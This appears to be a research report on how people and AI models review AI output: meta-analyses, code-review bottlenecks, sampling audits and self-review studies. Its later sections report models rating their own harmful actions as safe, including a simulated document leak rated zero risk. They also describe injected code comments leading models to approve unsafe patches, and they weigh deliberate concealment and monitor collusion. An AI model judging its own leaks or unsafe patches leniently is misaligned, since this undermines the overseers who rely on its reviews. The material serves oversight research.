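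Researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and highlights the passage in the file that supports each recommendation. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Gains were largest for requirements that involved searching long documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. The students had more time than court staff, so the assistant might help staff more. But staff with four minutes per case might accept the recommendations without reading the highlighted passages.

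An AI's suggestions can improve people's answers without making them good at catching its mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave online participants the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small model, was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

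Across the wider set of questions, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9%. Using the human answer in exactly those cases would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. The best method tested, which relied on stated confidence, reached 69.3%. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should step in.

### Are people and AI better together?

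Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. In most of these, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. *AutoAnalysis*, an update the same researchers published in October 2026, covers newer experiments with generative AI.

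Both analyses report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means the average person with AI did better than about 69% of people without it.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

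AI usually improved people's work, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The last figure for 2026 uses only the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone. Both analyses compare the combination with whichever did better in the results, which an organisation can't know when it is choosing a process. Picking the winner afterwards also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because some winners will have scored higher partly by chance.

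In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%.

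The 69% accuracy means that people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For example, if they corrected 10 of the AI's 27 mistakes in 100 reviews, they must also have overruled it on 14 reviews it had judged correctly. A reviewer who can change the AI's answers needs to recognise correct ones as well as wrong ones. As models improve, human review will lower accuracy on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews, unless reviewers get information the model lacks or handle only the cases where they do better.

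The 2026 update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they did when the fact-checkers took only the uncertain sentences. That finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. For the update, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and a model from another company checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors.

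AI explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger improvements over people alone in the update. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and suggests why results vary. When participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, explanations were associated with human–AI combinations that outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, but without that feedback they were associated with combinations that did worse than the better of the two.

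Nobody has confirmed this in a direct experiment that varies the feedback, but it fits the problem reviewers face. A programmer who approves a destructive command may discover the mistake within minutes and read the next request more carefully, but a court attorney who approves a faulty claim against someone who never came to court will probably never hear about the error.

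## When AI produces more than people can read

Reviewers can catch errors only in work they have time to read. Coding agents increase the number of changes awaiting review without adding reviewers, which leaves less time for each change.

### Review as a queue

Suppose a team's reviewers can check 50 code changes a week and its programmers submit 45. Changes still wait, because some weeks are busier than others and some changes take longer to check. In the simplest standard queue model, the average time from submission to approval, in weeks, is 1 divided by the difference between weekly capacity and weekly submissions.

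| Changes submitted per week | Average time to approval, in working days |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 1 |
| 48 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 5 |
| 55 | Grows without limit |

Waits for review lengthen sharply even before a team reaches its capacity. If the team can review 50 changes a week but receives 55, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches two weeks' work after 20 weeks.

Few teams let that continue, so either reviewers spend less time on each change or the team merges some changes unchecked. In the earlier batch of 1,000 items with 50 errors, suppose a full check catches 80% of errors but reviewers have time for only 500 full checks. If they check a random half, they catch 20 errors and miss the other 30. Giving every item half the time works better only if the shorter check catches more than 40% of errors.

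Shallow checks are also harder to notice than a backlog. Programmers complain when their changes wait for a week, but a two-minute approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combines their public activity with Microsoft's internal records to find when each developer first used an AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request, a proposed change for someone to review.

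Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so comparing adopters with typical developers would exaggerate the tool's effect. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. The earlier date also made it less likely that the comparison group was using AI privately. The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

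| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding up the effects of the three tools gives the paper's headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals are approximate because they combine autocomplete users from 2022 with agent users from 2025.

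Busy periods may still explain part of the increase. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, were making 23% more commits months later, much less than the 109% increase for supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that work and the output of the stage before. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. It is high for butter and margarine in baking, because a cook who runs short of one can use the other, and zero for bicycle frames and wheels, because extra frames are useless without wheels. At 0.25, code and human effort are much closer to frames and wheels.

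Their economic model shows what this implies. If the work arriving at a stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output grows by a factor of

**(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in incoming work raises a stage's output by about 0.75%, but this ratio holds only for small increases. Doubling the incoming work raises output by 43%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%. The next stage shrinks the gain again. If the formula is applied at all five steps from lines of code to releases, a tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by about 9%.

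Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help at later stages. If future agents take over more of those stages, the bottleneck could ease.

The 0.25 is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the autocomplete results alone, assumed that every stage works the same way, and call the evidence suggestive. It also covers all human effort, including design and coordination, not only review. For supervised agents, lines of code increased by 741% but pull requests by only 65%, so most of the shrinkage happens before anyone opens a pull request. Part of that gap may only reflect wordier code. A release can also contain more new features than before, which a count of releases would miss.

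Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. Their finding that much of the gain disappears before release does not obviously promote that tool.

Releasing more software does not guarantee that people will use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than those from earlier months had. The apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover them than before.

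### What happens inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines review more directly. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed similarly, which is plausible if the timing of adoption depended on things like legal approval.

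They measured output by counting completed tasks and features in the firms' project-tracking software. The table compares their results for agents with the GitHub results for supervised agents.

| | Developers on GitHub | Software firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Final output | Releases +20% | No clear increase in completed work, and at most 12% |

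Both studies find that output grows much less than code. The large gap between their estimates for lines of code probably has a lot to do with how each defines an adopter. The GitHub study follows individuals who used the tools, while the other counts a firm as an adopter even if many of its programmers rarely use them.

The GitHub and firm results are closer from pull requests onwards. On GitHub, releases grew about a third as much as pull requests in percentage terms. In the firms, completed work grew at most about half as much as pull requests. Chen and Stratton also looked for signs that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden growth in output, and found none.

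They mainly add evidence from the reviews themselves. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more requests for revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, reports that review time rose by 49% and the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

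Returned work has to be reviewed again. If every revision is as likely to be returned as the original, 100 pull requests need about 115 reviews when 13% of submissions are returned and 133 when 25% are. With 23% more pull requests as well, the number of reviews rises by about 43%. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of workers who review rose by only 14%.

The article attributes this to the quality of the drafts, since pull requests had not become significantly larger. But reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told the researchers about a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, introduced after such code had caused outages. Better agents would shorten the queue if poor drafts are the cause, but if the approval rule is the cause, they will help only when managers trust them enough to relax it.

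Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, suggested other reasons for flat output when it discussed an early version of the study. Firms may have used AI mostly for low-risk chores, and programmers may have spent the time they saved on testing or tidying old code. These reasons could partly explain the flat output, but not why reviews took longer.

### What engineers report

Engineers describe a similar problem. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe human reviewers are overloaded.

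In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviews had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do but not every detail. Many reviews may therefore be shallow. Only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach customers, so most organisations would struggle to tell whether shallower reviews let more errors through.

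Two-thirds of respondents said pull requests had grown, whereas Pipeline Mag reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in their size in the firm data. The survey is more recent, but it relies on people's impressions.

Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. This shortens the review queue, but the agents may overlook their own mistakes. Seventy-four percent said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which takes time and doesn't catch errors the AI missed.

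AI review has not yet clearly solved the volume problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether programmers who used AI review more, or saw more of its comments, had less difficulty with review volume. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. But overloaded teams may be the most eager to use AI review, which would hide a benefit. Also, only 1% of respondents had no experience of it, so there was almost nobody to compare with.

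The firm data cannot settle the question either, because the firms had barely tried having AI both write and review code. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of them used AI review tools by March 2026, but that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

### Making better use of reviewers

The direct remedy is to move people to where work piles up. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more staff for the late stages, such as merging and releasing software. Turning an author into a reviewer both reduces submissions and adds review capacity.

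Splitting a large change into smaller ones can make each review easier, but it is safe only when the parts are largely independent. A reviewer has to consider how the edited functions affect one another, and ten functions form 45 pairs. Splitting them into two changes of five leaves only 10 pairs to check in each review, but neither reviewer may check the 25 pairs that span the two changes.

Teams can also review an agent's plan before it writes any code. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas because programming time was expensive, and that review is now "the only gate left". Approving plans restores an earlier gate, where rejecting a bad idea takes a few minutes and keeps a large pull request out of the queue. The finished code still needs tests or some other check.

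A third option is to sort changes by risk and focus on the riskiest ones. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review any change to payments, access rights, databases or shared interfaces, whether a person or an AI wrote it. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their changes until their record improves.

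Suppose the riskier half of the 1,000-item batch contains 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who use their 500 full checks on that half catch 32 errors, compared with 20 when they choose items at random. They could do still better by considering how much damage an error would do as well as how likely it is.

Sorting changes by risk works only if someone can recognise the risky ones. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Errors in changes judged safe also go unnoticed unless someone checks at least some of those changes.

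### Sampling audits

A sampling audit checks a random sample of outputs to estimate how many are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the chance that a sample of n items contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a sample of 50 this is about 39%, so an auditor would usually find no errors. A 95% chance of including an error requires a sample of about 300.

| Sample size | Chance of including an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
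|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, the sample an auditor needs for 95% confidence of finding at least one error is 3 divided by the error rate. By the same rule, if the auditor finds no errors in 300 items, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but if the auditor finds none in 50, it could still be almost 6%.

The total number of outputs hardly affects these figures. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a million outputs as for 10,000, so if an author's output grows a hundredfold, reviewers can still audit it without reading much more.

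The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who catches only 60% of them needs about 500 items instead of 300. If the auditor cannot recognise a certain kind of error, enlarging the sample will not reveal it.

An audit also leaves most errors in place. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and the other 97 will remain. The audit is most useful when errors share a cause. For example, if an agent misreads one date format, finding one case lets the team fix the fault and search for the others. Sampling is a poor safeguard against an isolated error that could bankrupt the company.

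### Loosening review in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that uses both risk limits and sampling, described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

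The table shows the chance that each stage would include at least one case of a harmful error. The figure for the last stage is based on an assumed sample of 20 prescriptions a week for a year.

| Patients affected | First 100 | Next 400 | A year of weekly samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4% | 10% |

The full review of 500 patients would almost certainly include an error that affects one patient in 100, but would probably miss an error that affects one in 1,000. The weekly samples could eventually reveal the rarer error, but many patients might receive a bad prescription first. If the system treated 1,000 people a week and harmed one of them, a sample of 20 would have a 2% chance of including that person.

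The physician also becomes less able to protect patients from errors at each stage. In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment, but the physician can still tell them to stop. Once sampling begins, the physician can do this only for the few patients whose prescriptions are sampled.

Some harms would not show up in a prescription review at any stage. A physician could notice that a cream contains something the patient reported being allergic to, but could not see a reaction that starts two weeks later. Finding those reactions requires contacting patients afterwards, as researchers did in the Penda trial. Every patient could receive an automated message asking about side effects, and physicians would read only the worrying replies.

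A clean record may also go out of date. It describes the version of the AI that treated those 500 patients, so a major update would be a good reason to return to full review.

Even if the physician found no harmful errors in the first 500 cases, the true rate could be as high as six per 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for skin creams whose usual side effect is irritation, but it would be harder to accept for the nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions that another company's AI can already renew in Utah.

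## A model reviewing its own work

The quickest way to check a model's work is to have the same model review it. The review takes seconds and nobody has to read anything, which helps explain why so many firms let coding agents review their own code. But whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake.

### How a draft influences its own review

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It chooses each piece using probabilities that depend on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier words. Suppose a user asks how many working days there are between two dates, and the model answers 23 and explains why, but the right answer is 22. If the user then types "Please check that," the model writes its verdict as a continuation of the question, its wrong answer and its explanation.

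The explanation may help, because it shows the step that went wrong. But in most of the text that models learn from, a writer who has just argued for 23 goes on to agree with it. The model is therefore more likely to confirm the answer than if it were given the question alone.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When tested on these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%.

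*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) directly measured the effect of earlier errors. The researchers gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then named a word in each turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less often a model updated the total correctly at turn 100, even though it was not penalized for starting from a wrong total. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

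Models do more than copy their earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that could see their correct first answer changed it only 8.8% of the time. When researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one, the models changed it 74.5% of the time, so their final answers still depended on the question. A model's own mistake is probably harder for it to reject than a planted one, because it was plausible enough for the model to produce.

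### Early gains and what explained them

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, then repeatedly write feedback on it and use that feedback to revise it, up to four times. The prompts included examples of specific feedback, such as advice to replace a slow calculation with a formula. Across seven tasks, this process raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but it barely helped with mathematics.

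| Task (GPT-4) | First draft | After self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

ChatGPT's feedback on its own math answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of those answers were wrong. The other 6% of its feedback could have caught at most about a quarter of the wrong answers.

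Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why some studies had found that self-correction improved reasoning. In several of them, the researchers had used the answer key to stop the model's revisions as soon as it was right, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Without the key, accuracy fell.

| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
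|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The GPT-4 rows come from samples of 200 questions, so its maths score fell from 191 correct answers to 178. The request to look for problems probably contributed a lot to GPT-3.5's collapse on common-sense questions, because the wrong options in that test often sound relevant and the request can push a model towards one of them.

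Self-review raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils, and a model that is already accurate has few wrong answers to correct. If 95.5% of its answers are right and the review corrects half of the wrong ones, accuracy rises by 2.25 percentage points. Spoiling 2.4% of the right answers would cancel that gain.

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-review came from a poor original prompt. When the task was to fit many concepts into a sentence, the review prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt. When the researchers put those requirements in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

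Self-review also takes computing time that the model could use for new attempts. One round needs three requests, for an answer, feedback and a revised answer. When Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 answer each maths problem three times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### The same error under another name

A model may leave an error in place because it is unable to recognise it, or because it fails to do so despite being able to. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by putting the same error in two places. Either the user says that 1 + 1 is 3, or the claim appears in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model can continue.

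Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot", which is one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's but only 21% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example answers that teach a model to be helpful are mostly polished, so they seldom show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one small model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. The models evidently already had much of the knowledge they needed.

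These errors were planted, however, and many were trivial. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author made no difference for the great majority.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and their training includes many examples of going back to fix a mistake. Tsui found that these models had little or no blind spot. Sinha and colleagues found that wrong totals in earlier turns did not make reasoning models less accurate.

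Other tests are less encouraging. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that most of the reasoning after the first candidate answer confirmed that answer instead of changing it. This is a problem when the first answer is wrong. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step was wrong, the final answer usually was too. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's answers without any working to its answers after full reasoning, and found that the full reasoning often arrived at the same wrong answer.

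*RiddleBench* (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ 32B to judge flawed solutions to puzzles. It recognised the flaws in 17.3% of its own solutions and 44.1% of another model's. The two sets contained different mistakes, and QwQ's own set consisted entirely of mistakes it had already failed to avoid, so the gap doesn't show how much authorship matters.

For longer written answers, the main difficulty seems to be knowing what to fix. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements that an answer must meet in full to pass. Over five turns of unaided self-review, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. Longer reasoning improved Gemini's answers overall but did not make its later revisions much more useful. Results varied by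 field; in law, Gemini gained 5 points and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8.

The best models are now well ahead of those, and training can improve self-review. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task. But in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models got worse at recognising correct answers over repeated rounds of self-correction, although the corrections still fixed more answers than they spoiled.

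### One action in three places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements to test whether a model's assessment of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation.

| Arrangement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | The user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating |
| Previous turn | The action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating |
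| Same turn | The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply |

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the action more favourably in the second and third arrangements than in the first. It differs from a model's preference for its own writing when comparing several texts, because here the text stays the same across arrangements. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

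In one test, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) to fix real software problems, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect reviewer scores 1.

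GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patches appeared in a previous turn, and 0.89 when they appeared in the same turn. In 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, it would rank about one pair the wrong way round in a fresh context and 11 in the same turn. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so raising them all equally would not have changed it. It fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones.

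Converting to catch rates gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. The table assumes that the ratings of good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width, that the team accepts a 10% false alarm rate, and that 50 items are wrong, as in the earlier example.

| AUROC | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 1 |
| 0.92 | 76% | 12 |
| 0.89 | 67% | 16 |

Few reviewers come close to 0.99 in practice. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' tests missed more than a quarter of known bugs. These patches may have been unusually easy to judge, so the size of the drop may be different for harder work.

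The researchers also tested security by adding code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and contained unsafe requests, such as one for a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely.

The computer-use tests produced some extreme reversals in risk ratings. In a simulation where an AI assistant handled company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had forced them to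 click it.

Simply telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings of the same unsafe patches usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not reliably reduce the bias either. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors did not affect reasoning models, but in the running-total task, those models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model rating its own patch has to read the patch, so it cannot avoid its earlier text in the same way.

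In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when models rated work they had actually just produced. When the researchers placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's earlier turn, as if Claude had written them, Claude still scored 0.99. A company that tests self-review on a fixed set of patches written by others could therefore expect a score of 0.99 and get about 0.9 in use. It might also set the passing mark too low, because it would not have seen how generously the model rates its own failures. The computer-use tests showed some bias even towards actions the model had not produced, so a fixed set can sometimes reveal the problem.

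Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks. They did not test agents that work for hours and have many earlier decisions in their conversations, and they saw few cases of a model taking a seriously harmful action unprompted. The size of the bias in those conditions is unknown.

### Commitment, missing knowledge and concealment

A model might approve its own mistake because its earlier text biases its review, because it does not know enough to see the mistake, or because it is deliberately hiding what it did. Reviewing the work in a fresh context helps distinguish these explanations.

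| Explanation | Likely result in a fresh context | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to earlier text | The model finds the error | Review in a fresh context |
| Missing knowledge | The model misses the error again | Test results, sources or a more knowledgeable reviewer |
| Deliberate concealment | The model may recognise its work and still hide the error | A reviewer with no reason to protect the author |

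Khullar and colleagues' results concern commitment. Each arrangement used the same model and patch, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why the ratings changed.

Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that missing knowledge is often the larger problem, since models missed at least 89% of these errors even when they appeared to be someone else's. Some of those misses may have other causes, because a model can overlook an error it has the knowledge to find. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested recognised far more of their own mistakes, but the researchers had designed the questions to provoke mistakes of this kind. The benefit of a fresh context therefore depends on which mistakes a model makes.

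The study offers little support for concealment. A model protecting its own work would have reason to be more lenient when told that it was the author, but telling it so barely changed the ratings. This evidence is weak, because the model might not believe what it is told. Khullar and colleagues think scheming is an unlikely cause of the bias, but point out that the result can look like collusion between an agent and its monitor. A model's approval of its own harmful actions is not enough to show that it is scheming, and its self-review can be unreliable even if it is not.

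### When self-review helps

Self-review works much better when the model receives information it did not produce. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, using the answer key to decide when to stop revising raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in maths from 75.9% to 84.3%. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but most of that gain came from the key. Those questions have five options, so a model guessing at random among the untried ones would have reached about 88% after two more guesses.

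Real work doesn't come with an answer key, but software tests can partly replace one. When a test fails, the model learns that something is wrong and often where to look, whereas a model that reviews its code by reading it has to discover both. Tests catch a fault only if they cover the faulty behaviour, and they will not reveal that the programmer asked for the wrong feature.

A checklist can help a model correct its own answers. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the requirements for each answer, without saying which ones it had failed, its pass rate after five turns was 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the list. When told which requirements it had failed, Gemini reached 94.7%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. The checklist was also the marking scheme, so an ordinary user's list would probably help less. AAAI's reviewing system used a simpler version of this method to check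 its drafts for unsupported claims.

A fresh context removes the text the model has committed itself to. Anthropic reports that its agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Having a separate agent judge the work helped considerably but did not immediately remove the leniency.

Measured gains from reviewing in a fresh context vary. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review the work. The scores below combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct.

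| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh context clearly worked better than a second review in the same conversation, but its lead over a single self-review could be due to chance. The paper's first version had claimed an advantage over a single self-review as well, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that one set of self-review results could not be verified. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a later experiment by Song found that another round of review also made performance worse, with 62% more false alarms.

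Song's test may understate the value of a fresh context. The errors were planted, so the model had not argued for them earlier in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that self-review looks better on planted errors than on a model's own. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) found that a fresh conversation probably helps coding agents modestly when they try again after failing. Two runs that switched to a fresh conversation solved 222 and 219 exercises, compared with 215 to 217 in three runs that kept the old one.

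A fresh reviewer also lacks useful information. Suppose a developer asks for unconfirmed commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the model writes a design that gives them five minutes. The design is clear and consistent, so a reviewer who has not seen the request has no reason to object. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects like this one in 47 software designs and gave the designs to new sessions of one model. Some sessions saw only the design, and others also saw the conversation that had supposedly produced it.

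| Planted defect | Caught from the design alone | Caught with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake visible in the design | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Agreed decision left out | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Requirement that contradicts the agreement | 0.2% | 98.3% |

The last row is extreme because Farrag chose contradictions that nobody could detect from the design alone. The first row is more surprising because the reviewer caught almost as many visible mistakes with the conversation as without it, even though the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. That fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a statement of authorship does little harm by itself. However, the reviewer had not actually written the design, so Farrag's test does not show that a model could safely reread the conversation in which it made the mistakes.

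A compromise is to give the fresh reviewer the work and a list of what the user asked for, but not the author's reasoning. Song's reviewers did no better when they also saw the original request, perhaps because most of the planted errors were visible in the work itself. The list matters more for errors like the five-minute expiry, which only someone who knows about the 60 seconds can catch.

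## A second model as the reviewer

A model that reviews its own work in a fresh conversation can't see the reasoning behind it, but it still has the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge. A team can instead ask another company's model to do the review. How much this helps depends on whether the second model judges the work more fairly and whether it makes different mistakes.

### Why models favour their own writing

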